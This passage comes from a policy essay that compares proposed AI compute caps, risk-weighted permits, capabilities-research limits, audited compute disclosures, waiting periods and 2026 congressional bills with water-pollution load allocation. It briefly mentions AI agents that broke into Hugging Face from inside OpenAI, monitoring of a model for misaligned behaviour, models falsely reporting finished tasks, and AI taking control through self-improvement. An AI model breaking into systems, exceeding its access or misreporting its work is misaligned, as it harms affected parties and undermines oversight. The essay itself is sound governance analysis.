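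| 10 | 5 | Sells 5 |
| 20 | 5 | Sells 15 |

The reduction in use therefore comes entirely from the price, and a tax of 0.03 per unit would have the same effect. But the proof assumes the price instead of deriving it from the cap, so the theorem doesn't show that this way of handing out allowances would produce a price. If every company were like this one and had an allowance of 10, all of them would want to sell and none would want to buy. The price would fall to zero, and each would go back to using 10 units. To support a price of 0.03, the regulator would have to hand out only 5 units per company.

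The model also leaves out what customers pay. A company that earns more from each unit than it spends on power and allowances has a reason to keep serving customers. The proof also covers only one year, so it ignores how output affects later allowances. Under the benchmark, a company that uses more compute this year can expect a larger allowance in future years, which weakens the incentive to cut back.

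The cap is meant to save energy and help smaller companies compete. Bornstein and Bedi also mention a possible safety benefit, that more competition would leave a few companies with less control over advanced AI. But even if the cap reduced compute as intended, it might not reduce harmful answers. The allowances do not depend on what a model can do or what its answers contain, so a developer could meet the cap by switching to a smaller model that gives harmful answers more often.

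The cap might also make some safeguards more expensive. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools, which takes significant compute. If that monitoring counted towards the cap, each check would use allowances that the company could otherwise sell or use to answer customers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have used no allowances, because the cap covers only computation for customers.

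## Proposed caps and permits for named developers, 2026

A cap on computation for customers would have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and a cap on each training run misses the experiments that precede it. In 2026 several researchers and members of Congress proposed rules that would cover more of a developer's work. Some would limit how much of their compute developers use to make AI more capable, and others would require developers to get approval for their models.

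### Who would hold the permit?

A factory's discharge pipe stays in one place, and its operator needs a permit for it. A company with ten factories needs ten permits, because each river can take a different amount of pollution. An AI developer may run experiments in five rented data centres, combine what it learns into one model, and use that model to write training data for the next model. A regulator could attach a permit to any stage of this work.

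| Permit for | Advantage | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | The developer can estimate the compute in advance | Experiments, and any number of runs just below the limit |
| A finished model | Inspectors have one thing to test | Research that goes into later models |
| A data centre | Inspectors can find the building | Work that the developer moves to another building |
| A company | One holder answers for all its compute | Smaller companies, and work that outsiders do for it |

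In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating AI companies, selected mainly by features such as their spending on AI research instead of the compute used for a single model. Much of the risk depends on practices that apply to all of a company's models, such as how it protects them from theft and how it uses them before release. A permit for the company would also cover its experiments, which a permit for each training run would miss.

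A rule for large companies doesn't cover a small one that builds a dangerous model cheaply. The regulator also has to decide whether to count a developer's partners and subsidiaries as part of the company, since the developer can pay them to do some of its research.

### Permits weighted by risk

In February 2026 Christoph proposed a compute cap shared by several companies. A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, and would limit the total compute for those runs in a given period. Developers would need tradable permits measured in units of compute.

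Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and their findings would help determine a *risk multiplier*. Suppose two developers each plan a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and permits for that much compute cost $100 million.

| Developer | Multiplier | Permits needed, FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | 0.8 | 0.8 × 10²⁶ | $80 million |
| Weak safeguards | 1.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | $150 million |

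The developer with weak safeguards could save $70 million by making them as good as its competitor's, so it would have a reason to spend up to that much on improving them.

The multiplier resembles the adjustment used to calculate "trade-equalized" pounds of nitrogen in Long Island Sound. Engineers there can estimate how much of a plant's nitrogen reaches the damaged water. Nobody has a comparable way to show that one training run is nearly twice as dangerous as another, so the evaluators would have to rely heavily on judgment, with tens of millions of dollars at stake for developers.

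The multiplier also affects how much total compute the cap allows. With permits for 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, developers could perform 3.75 × 10²⁶ operations if they all had a multiplier of 0.8, but only 2 × 10²⁶ if they all had 1.5. This difference makes sense if the multipliers are right. If evaluators set them too low, the cap becomes looser without the regulator deciding to loosen it.

Christoph would enforce the scheme with random audits and escalating penalties. He would use money from permit auctions to pay for audits and evaluations in countries that lack them. He acknowledges that regulators would have to define a high-stakes run, stop developers from splitting their work into pieces below the threshold, and keep the monitoring from turning into government surveillance of private innovation.

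He also recalls that the European Union issued too many carbon permits at first, and their price crashed before regulators tightened the cap. An AI regulator would have less time to correct the same mistake if developers need only a third as much compute each year as the year before to reach a given level of ability.

### From minimum shares to a 15% cap

The AI Futures Project wants to slow research at the leading companies while they continue to serve customers. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. In August the AI Futures Project responded with four options for the United States:

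- Companies would temporarily stop improving their models, for instance by spending all their compute on customers.
- Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and at least 25% on safety research.
- Companies would do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government would set a maximum.

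The two minimum shares leave only 5% for everything else, including making models more capable. The company would have to publish all the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions, so using that share to make its models more capable would give its discoveries to competitors. Auditors would therefore not have to decide whether the research was really about safety. The government would also test how fast the models were improving and adjust the shares, much as a state revises a pollution load after monitoring the river.

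In November, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project instead proposed a maximum share for capabilities R&D. Their *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) illustrates the change with an imaginary company.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results reused in training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
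| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer work that feeds into training counts towards the capabilities share, which therefore falls from 66% to 20%.

In a blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an *intelligence explosion* by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. They expect a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, and they want governments to use that time to set up more lasting rules.

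The length of the delay depends on how much research slows with less compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A company that went from 66% to 15% would have 4.4 times less compute for capabilities research, which by this rule would make that research about 2.8 times slower. The table applies that factor to intelligence explosions of different lengths.

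| Length without a cap | Length with a cap | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8.5 months | 5.5 months |
| 6 months | 17 months | 11 months |
| 12 months | 34 months | 22 months |

The estimated one-year delay applies to an intelligence explosion that would otherwise last about six and a half months. The same cap could delay a longer one by nearly two years, so the estimate depends on predicting the length of an event that has never happened. The calculation also assumes that every leading company obeys the cap and that their total compute would be the same with or without it.

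### A share of a growing total

Because the cap is a percentage, a company can do more capabilities research whenever it gets more chips. The next table shows how much a 15% cap would allow as OpenAI's total grew from 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

| Total compute, in H100-equivalents | Allowed for capabilities R&D |
|---|---|
| 1.7 million | 255,000 |
| 3.4 million | 510,000 |
| 7.5 million | 1.1 million |

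A company that had the equivalent of 1.7 million chips and used 66% of them for capabilities research before the cap would have used about 1.1 million. Once its total had grown 4.4-fold, it could use that many for research again without breaking the cap. Research would still be slower than without the cap, but the amount allowed would rise with the company's total, just as the mercury limit per tonne of chlorine allows more mercury when a plant makes more chlorine. A company could therefore do more research if it bought extra chips for its customers.

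A limit in H100-equivalents for each company would be closer to a wasteload allocation than a percentage cap, because it would not grow with the business. The regulator would have to decide how much capabilities research is acceptable in total and how to divide that amount among competitors. A percentage cap avoids both decisions and applies the same percentage to companies of different sizes, although the largest company keeps its lead.

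### Comparing a compute report with a water report

Capping capabilities research requires measuring it, so Dean and Larsen begin with *verified compute allocation disclosures* (VCAD), which are regular, independently audited reports of how a company uses its compute. The closest equivalent in water law is the discharge monitoring report.

**Logging.** The company would record every job on its chips, including the person or AI agent that started it, the type of chip and the hours used. For inference, it would also record the model, the number of tokens and whether the results later went into training. This record would be more complete than a water report, because a sewage plant usually tests samples taken at set times and the operator has to assume that the water in between was similar. However, some customers do not let the company keep their conversations, so auditors would have to classify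 that work without reading it.

**Converting to one unit.** Phosphorus can be reported in kilograms without any conversion, but companies use several generations of chips from different makers, so the report has to convert them to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Suppose a company uses 200,000 H100s for customers and 100,000 newer chips for research. If a newer chip counts as two H100s, research takes 50% of the compute. If it counts as three, research takes 60%. Two companies could report different shares for the same work because they chose different ratios, so Dean and Larsen would have each company publish its ratios.

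Staff and AI systems would classify each job as capabilities research or something else. They would also estimate how much compute was idle because chips were spare, broken or not yet in use. Classifying jobs has no real equivalent in a water report, because a laboratory can identify zinc regardless of the factory owner's intentions, while whether a training experiment counts as capabilities research may depend on what the company learns from it.

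**Auditing.** In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says an auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see is doing what the company reports and that the company is not using other compute elsewhere. An inspector who suspects a factory has a secret pipe can test the river for zinc. Hidden research leaves nothing comparable to sample, though an auditor can look for unexplained chips and electricity use.

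Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks, more often than water permits usually require. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, doubts that quarterly reports would be frequent enough for AI in 2027. Each two-week report would give the shares, the method, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and an estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research. The company would choose them at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked.

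If mislabelled projects made up 10% of the compute outside capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one. At 1%, the chance would be about 26%. Someone would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the project's description.

Lifland argues that almost every plan for pacing needs reports like these, even if it does not mention compute. Without them, a company could follow a safeguard rule on the chips that auditors can see and ignore it on the rest. The only exceptions are extreme measures, such as switching the chips off.

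Anthropic already publishes some of this information voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how it allocates compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people can oversee its agents. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures from within the company. However, a company can stop publishing voluntary reports when the figures become embarrassing.

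Knowingly falsifying a discharge monitoring report is a crime. Dean and Larsen propose that companies first include their compute reports in the safety plans that California's SB 53 requires. The reports would later move into financial disclosures or become a legal duty with serious penalties. They expect chief executives who could be liable for a false report to investigate their own companies more carefully.

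Companies could still game the reports. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to get around it. They argue that extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. To be sure that actual use stayed within 15%, a regulator would have to include a margin of safety and set the reported limit at 9%. The EU, by comparison, lets developers estimate training compute to within 30%.

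### What counts as capabilities research?

Suppose a team studies why a model falsely reports that it has finished a task. Fixing this would make the model more honest but also more useful, so the developer could sell it for more demanding work. Dean and Larsen would count the whole project as capabilities research, because they count anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. They concede that the category is hard to define precisely and that many cases are borderline.

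*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three conditions for a definition. Limiting the work the definition covers should slow AI progress considerably. That effect should hold even if companies redescribe their projects to avoid the limit. And reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

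The simplest definition of capabilities research that meets all three conditions counts everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield exclude some safety research so that companies can use their remaining compute to make AI safer. They also exclude serving customers, because outside access spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. If these boundaries proved too hard to enforce, they would consider counting narrow safety research and narrow product development as capabilities research.

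They would rather count a harmless project than miss one that speeds up AI. This makes the cap harder to evade, but it may hurt safety research. A project on honesty would use up part of the 15%, so a company would have to choose between it and an experiment that promised a better product. Congress accepted a similar drawback when it defined water pollutants broadly enough to include rock, sand and heat. But a safety researcher cannot remove the useful part of a discovery the way a factory can usually filter sand out of its discharge.

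Westover and Sheffield would not worry much about how to classify work that needs little compute, such as writing a paper or planning an experiment. This is reasonable for a cap on compute, but the cap would not limit an important idea that needs very little compute.

### Waiting instead of capping

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supports slowing AI down but considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large and that developers can make it safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls for legislation that requires risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators inside companies. He also wants it to set speed limits on frontier AI development to prevent *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors without people in control.

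One of his speed limits would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much each wait would delay superintelligence, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

| Wait for each new model | Delay to superintelligence |
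|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 126 days |

The waits add up over several models, but the total delay for the 60-day version is still only about four months, because researchers continue to work with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and this mechanism alone would not provide that much time. The one-year estimate for the 15% cap also comes from the AI Futures Project, so the figures do not independently confirm that the cap is better.

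annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, explains how a legal waiting period could work. During training, the developer would regularly save a copy of the model and send an auditor a *hash*, a short code calculated from the model's exact parameters. If the parameters changed, so would the code. The developer could then use that copy only for safety tests until the wait was over, though it could continue training it. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for example if the developer needed the new model to stop a harmful one.

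A waiting period has a practical advantage over a cap because nobody has to decide whether each experiment counts as capabilities research. But Lifland points out that auditors would still have to check that none of the company's chips were running a model too early and that the company was not getting help from another company's newer model.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo) judged a compute cap about as good as a waiting rule, or slightly better. Political feasibility aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting rule's benefits last longer. They thought the two were close enough that advocates should support whichever is clearly more feasible. Their preference for the cap carries limited weight because Dean helped design it.

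A company can also wait before each training run, but Lifland warns that researchers would keep improving their algorithms in the meantime. When the run began, it would use all those improvements at once. A cap that also limits experiments slows these improvements.

Lifland also separates *unconditional* pacing, such as a fixed cap on research compute, from *conditional* pacing, which applies only if a company fails a test or its models reach a certain level. The Clean Water Act's technology-based and water-quality-based limits differ in much the same way. A conditional limit would burden safe companies less, but someone would have to measure capability or risk well enough to decide when it applies.

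### Would slowing down help?

Leicht supports preparing to pace AI but finds limits on compute fairly easy to game. He would combine them with safety standards that companies must meet before continuing, and with limits on how fast AI may improve. He expects politicians to act whether or not researchers agree on a method, and he fears the government will shut down a company or ban new models if nobody has a workable plan by then. He therefore thinks even people who want rapid progress have a reason to help design something milder.

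Shifting compute to customers can appeal to people with different aims. Leicht reports that Mark Zuckerberg suggested Meta might move some compute from research to inference. The investor David Sacks, a prominent opponent of heavy AI regulation, is sceptical of recursive self-improvement, and Leicht takes his position to mean that companies should put more compute into good products. A company that moves compute because products are profitable can move it back when research looks more profitable, so this agreement might not last without a binding limit.

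The objection that China would catch up is stronger against some caps than others. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a research lead of a few months. If China had 1 unit of compute and used half of it for research, the United States could match that half-unit and have 8.5 units left for other uses, 17 times what China would have left. Slower development would also give American companies time to protect their models from theft, and might prevent accidents that would themselves cause delays.

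A cap looks less favorable to the United States when companies are compared individually. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. If the American company could use only 15% of its compute for capabilities research, it would have 0.53 units for that research for every unit the Chinese company has in total. A Chinese company that used 66% of its compute for the same purpose would have 0.66 units, about a quarter more. A cap of 19% would make them roughly equal. The American company might still be ahead because of better algorithms, but its advantage in chips would no longer help its research.

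Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the American companies did not, or if export controls on chips failed. Either would weaken the case for a strict American cap without an international agreement.

Forethought also warns that a slowdown could leave companies with unused resources. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, an international agreement to slow AI, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033. If the agreement collapsed then, an intelligence explosion might be 25 times as fast as it would have been at the start. A percentage cap has a milder version of this problem. If a company raised research from 15% of its compute back to 66%, it would have 4.4 times as much research compute overnight, because it could switch chips from serving customers to running experiments.

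A cap may also take compute from the wrong use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model of a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In this model, moving compute from customers to safety research does not change when new capabilities arrive. Moving it from capabilities research delays them, which gives safety research more time but exposes people to each level of risk for longer and makes customers wait for better models.

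In Gan's main example, the chance of a catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces it to 51%. The best rule that also cuts capabilities research does less than one percentage point better. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the first method reduces it to 14%, again within a point of the best rule. On these assumptions, a cap on capabilities research would add very little.

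The result depends heavily on how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which nobody has measured in the real world. It also depends on how much service customers are willing to lose. In Dean and Larsen's imaginary company, doubling the 4% for other research would take either about a fifth of the compute that serves customers or only a sixteenth of the compute for capabilities research.

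### Four bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three bills proposed in Congress: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. A fourth bill, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence.

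| Bill | What needs permission | Standard | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | No general licence, but the government can block a release | Federal safety standards | Government evaluators inside companies |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | The regulator's approval | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No general licence, but the government can block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standard | Independent organisations |
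| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development, after an initial pause | No superintelligence, and the new agency's rules | A new federal agency reviews and monitors models |

Only the SAFE AI Act, of the first three, directly addresses pacing. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Compute is an input, so the centre could impose something like a 15% cap. The quoted wording sets no number. Congress likewise left EPA to set the numbers for factories in 1972, and EPA missed its deadlines.

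Limits on inputs would work differently from limits on capabilities. A company can count its compute, as a factory can weigh its mercury, but it may not know how capable a model will be until it has trained and tested it. A limit on capability growth therefore resembles a limit on toxic units, which a plant can check only by testing the wastewater it has produced.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt dangerous models. If training became three times as efficient each year, developers could by then achieve the same results with about a fifth of the compute needed when the law passed, so a limit based on today's models would need revision before it took effect.

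The government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them. EPA could never have put an inspector in each of the 42,000 plants that had applied for permits by the mid-1970s, but a regulator could put one in each of five companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act relies on independent organisations instead of government evaluators. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas.

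The MONITOR Act comes closest of the four to a discharge permit, because it would make it illegal to release a covered model without approval. But a release licence does not limit how many people use a model or how much compute the company uses for the next one. A licence that covers only release also would not have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, since they were running inside OpenAI.

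The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described the original as setting stricter duties for larger developers and uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would not override stronger state laws, and neither would the SAFE AI Act or the MONITOR Act. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original, has not formally joined the revised version.

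Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill might make it harder for the government to stop the release of a dangerous model. Amodei published his broader outline for legislation the following month.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Read broadly, this might cover some models that people already use. The definition also includes AI that could plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government. The Act would stop advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models.

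Factories were in a similar position in 1970 and 1971, when the Refuse Act required permits that the Army Corps of Engineers had barely begun to issue. An AI agency would have far fewer applicants, but each review would probably be much harder. The pause would last until the agency was ready.

Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a company that violated the ban or the pause would face what the two sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The SAFE AI Act includes civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Closing a company that serves hundreds of millions of people would be so drastic that a regulator might hesitate to do it for anything short of a disaster. Evidence from water regulation suggests that ordinary fines work well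 when companies believe the regulator will impose them.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Hugging Face could have used such a rule to seek compensation for the break-in. Under the Clean Water Act, by contrast, a neighbour can bring a citizen suit to enforce a permit by pointing to a reported violation, without proving that the discharge did any damage. A comparable right for AI would need public reports and a numeric limit to compare them with.

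None of these bills is likely to pass soon in its present form. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. The SI Force, a White House body, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, so companies may have auditors before any federal law requires them to count their compute.

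## Trying to calculate a total allowable load for AI

No published proposal calculates a total allowable load for AI as a state does for a river. The two attempts below are new and use made-up loads, shares and traffic figures to show how the arithmetic would work.

One attempt covers chatbot answers that give unsafe help with self-harm, which occur often enough to be counted. The other covers a catastrophe that might happen only once. The table compares both with the earlier worked example of a river.

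| Term | River | Unsafe answers | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving body | The river below the outfall | Chatbot users in one country | Humanity |
| Standard | At most 1.0 mg/L | At most 200 serious injuries a year | A maximum yearly chance of catastrophe |
| Capacity | 70.6 pounds a day | 55,000 unsafe answers a day | The same chance, per month |
| Permitted sources | A sewage plant | Three developers | The leading developers |
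| Everyone else | Farms and upstream water | Small and foreign developers, downloadable models | The same, plus stolen models |
| Margin of safety | 10% | 10% | Unknown |

Someone has to choose the standard, as regulators in other dangerous industries have done. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one per billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

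AI companies mostly use *capability thresholds* instead, which trigger precautions once a model can do certain dangerous things. These don't set a level of harm that a regulator could divide among companies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the companies' safety plans and gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of the plans relied on words such as "severe" without any measurable condition.

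### Three developers and a daily total

Suppose one unsafe answer in 100,000 leads to a serious injury. A standard of 200 injuries a year then allows 20 million unsafe answers a year, or about 55,000 a day. The regulator holds back 10%, or 5,500, as a margin of safety. It estimates that small developers, foreign developers and downloadable models together produce 9,500 a day. That leaves 40,000 a day for the three permitted developers, which now produce 80,000.

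The regulator could tell each developer to halve its unsafe answers or set the same permitted rate for all three. A developer's permitted rate is its daily allocation divided by the number of answers it gives in a day.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a day | 2 billion | 500 million | 100 million |
| Unsafe answers a day now | 60,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Rate now, per 100,000 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
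| Allocation if each halves its load | 30,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Permitted rate, per 100,000 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Allocation if all have the same rate | 30,800 | 7,700 | 1,500 |
| Permitted rate, per 100,000 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 |

If every developer halved its load, developer C could keep a rate five times as high as developer B's. If all developers had to meet a common rate, C would have to cut its unsafe answers by 85% and B by only 23%. That would be hard on C if its customers were unusually vulnerable, since the rate depends on who writes to a chatbot as well as on how well it answers.

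The permitted rates would have to fall if traffic grew or if the other sources produced more. If those sources doubled their output to 19,000 a day, the three developers would share 30,500 instead of 40,000.

### From answers to injuries

To set these numbers, the regulator would need each developer's traffic in the country and its rate of unsafe answers in ordinary use. The three developers would have to use the same definition of an unsafe answer and graders of similar accuracy. OpenAI has shown that a developer can estimate such a rate from conversations with its own models. Estimating how many unsafe answers come from models that people run on their own computers would be harder, though a survey of users might give a rough figure.

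The hardest number to find is the share of unsafe answers that lead to an injury. People who ask about self-harm are already at higher risk, so a researcher can't find it just by counting injuries among those who received unsafe answers. It would also be unethical to give such answers to people chosen at random. The next table shows what happens to the same standard of 200 injuries a year if the true share is ten times higher or lower than the regulator assumed.

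| Unsafe answers that lead to an injury | Capacity, unsafe answers a day | What the three developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,500 | Stop entirely, and other sources still exceed the capacity |
| 1 in 100,000 | 55,000 | Halve their load |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 548,000 | Nothing |

A 10% margin of safety is far too small for this kind of uncertainty. The regulator would have to hold back 90% of its original estimate to protect against the first case, and that would leave the three developers with nothing.

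AI developers in Europe face a similar problem. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, calls for a safety margin when companies decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for abilities a model gains after testing, abilities the tests fail to bring out, and safeguards people get around. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but leaves its size to the company. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies' safety plans often have no margin.

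The regulator would also have to estimate how many cyberattacks would have happened without AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to list what makes such estimates hard. Databases of software flaws typically don't record whether an attacker used AI. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, attacks carried out without it will also become harder to find for comparison. Researchers may have to recruit volunteers and measure how much better they do with AI than without it.

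Despite these gaps, even a rough total would be useful because it would show whether overall risk is rising. Companies increasingly judge a new model by its *marginal risk*, the amount it adds compared with a baseline such as an earlier model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can climb unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. If each release raised the risk by 5% over the one before, twenty releases would multiply it by about 2.7, though no single release would look alarming.

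### One per cent a month

For catastrophic risk, the AI Futures Project suggests limiting the risk itself, for example by requiring each company to create less than 1% *existential risk* a month, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. It considers this kind of limit ideal if assessors can apply it well. A company could meet it by choosing safer but less efficient algorithms, which a cap on compute would not reward. But the project warns that assessing risk is subjective and that a government could do it badly or abuse it.

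A company at the ceiling has a 99% chance of getting through a month without a catastrophe. Its chance of getting through twelve months is 0.99¹², or about 89%, so its risk over a year is about 11%. If four companies are at the ceiling and their risks are independent, the chance that all four get through a month is 0.99⁴, or about 96.1%, so their combined risk is about 3.9% a month.

| Companies at the ceiling | Risk in one month | Risk in one year |
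|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 11% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 21% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 38% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 45% |

A risk of 11% a year is more than 1,000 times the risk of death that British regulators consider unacceptable at a nuclear plant, and in this case everyone could die. The AI Futures Project gave 1% a month only to illustrate the form of the rule. To keep the combined risk from four companies below 1% a year, a regulator would have to limit each company to about 0.02% a month, nearly fifty times less than in that illustration.

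The table also assumes that one company's failure doesn't make another's more likely. If all four rely on the same flawed safety method, they might fail in the same circumstances, and the combined risk could be as low as 1% a month. By contrast, four sewage plants that each release a pound of nitrogen release four pounds in total, whatever they have in common.

### Why nobody can share out the estimates

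*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high a chance of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. Even if governments agreed on an acceptable chance, they would still have to find out how much risk there was before they could divide it.

In May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts gave estimates for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population by 2030 at 1% if AI progresses rapidly and 0.08% if it progresses slowly. If the 1% were spread evenly over the four and a half years to the end of 2030, the risk would be about 0.02% a month for the whole industry. On that estimate, a ceiling of 1% per company would not restrict any of them. But the risk might be concentrated in a few months near the end of that period,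 and a catastrophe of this size is not the same as an existential one.

Estimates of AI's existential risk vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites figures from 0%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100%, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, with Geoffrey Hinton at around 50%. An earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, about 167 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12%.

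Suppose two assessors differ by the same factor about one company. If the first puts the company's risk at 2% a month, the second puts it at about 0.012%. The first would order the company to halve its risk. The second would let it become 80 times riskier, so a company that could choose its assessor would choose the second.

Some of this disagreement may shrink with study, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. But experts also disagree when they work through a narrower risk step by step, as nine cybersecurity experts did in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

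Murray and colleagues built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt. Nine experts estimated how AI would change these numbers for one of the attacks, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. They disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their estimates also varied more for more capable AI.

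Multiplying uncertain numbers makes the result much more uncertain. The last two columns of this invented example show the result if every number is half or twice the best guess.

| | Best guess | All halved | All doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Attempts each, per year | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $500,000 | $2 million |
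| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $3.1 million | $800 million |

The extremes differ by a factor of 256, though the errors would probably not all be in the same direction. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet. They published the figures partly to help find out where experts disagree, which is a good reason to make such estimates before anyone can use them to regulate.

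Water regulators also start with poor estimates, especially for farms, but they can improve them by sampling the river. A state can divide nitrogen among plants because each plant can measure whether it has kept to its share. An AI regulator cannot sample a catastrophe that has never happened. A company at the 1% ceiling has an 89% chance of a year without catastrophe, and a company fifty times safer has a chance of more than 99%. After such a year, the regulator would still have little idea whether a company was at the ceiling or far below it.

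### Do AI harms behave like a load?

Even perfect measurements would not be enough to justify the equation, which also depends on harms adding up, staying within the area the regulator controls, and decreasing as the load decreases. A river has the further advantage of diluting some pollutants and breaking others down.

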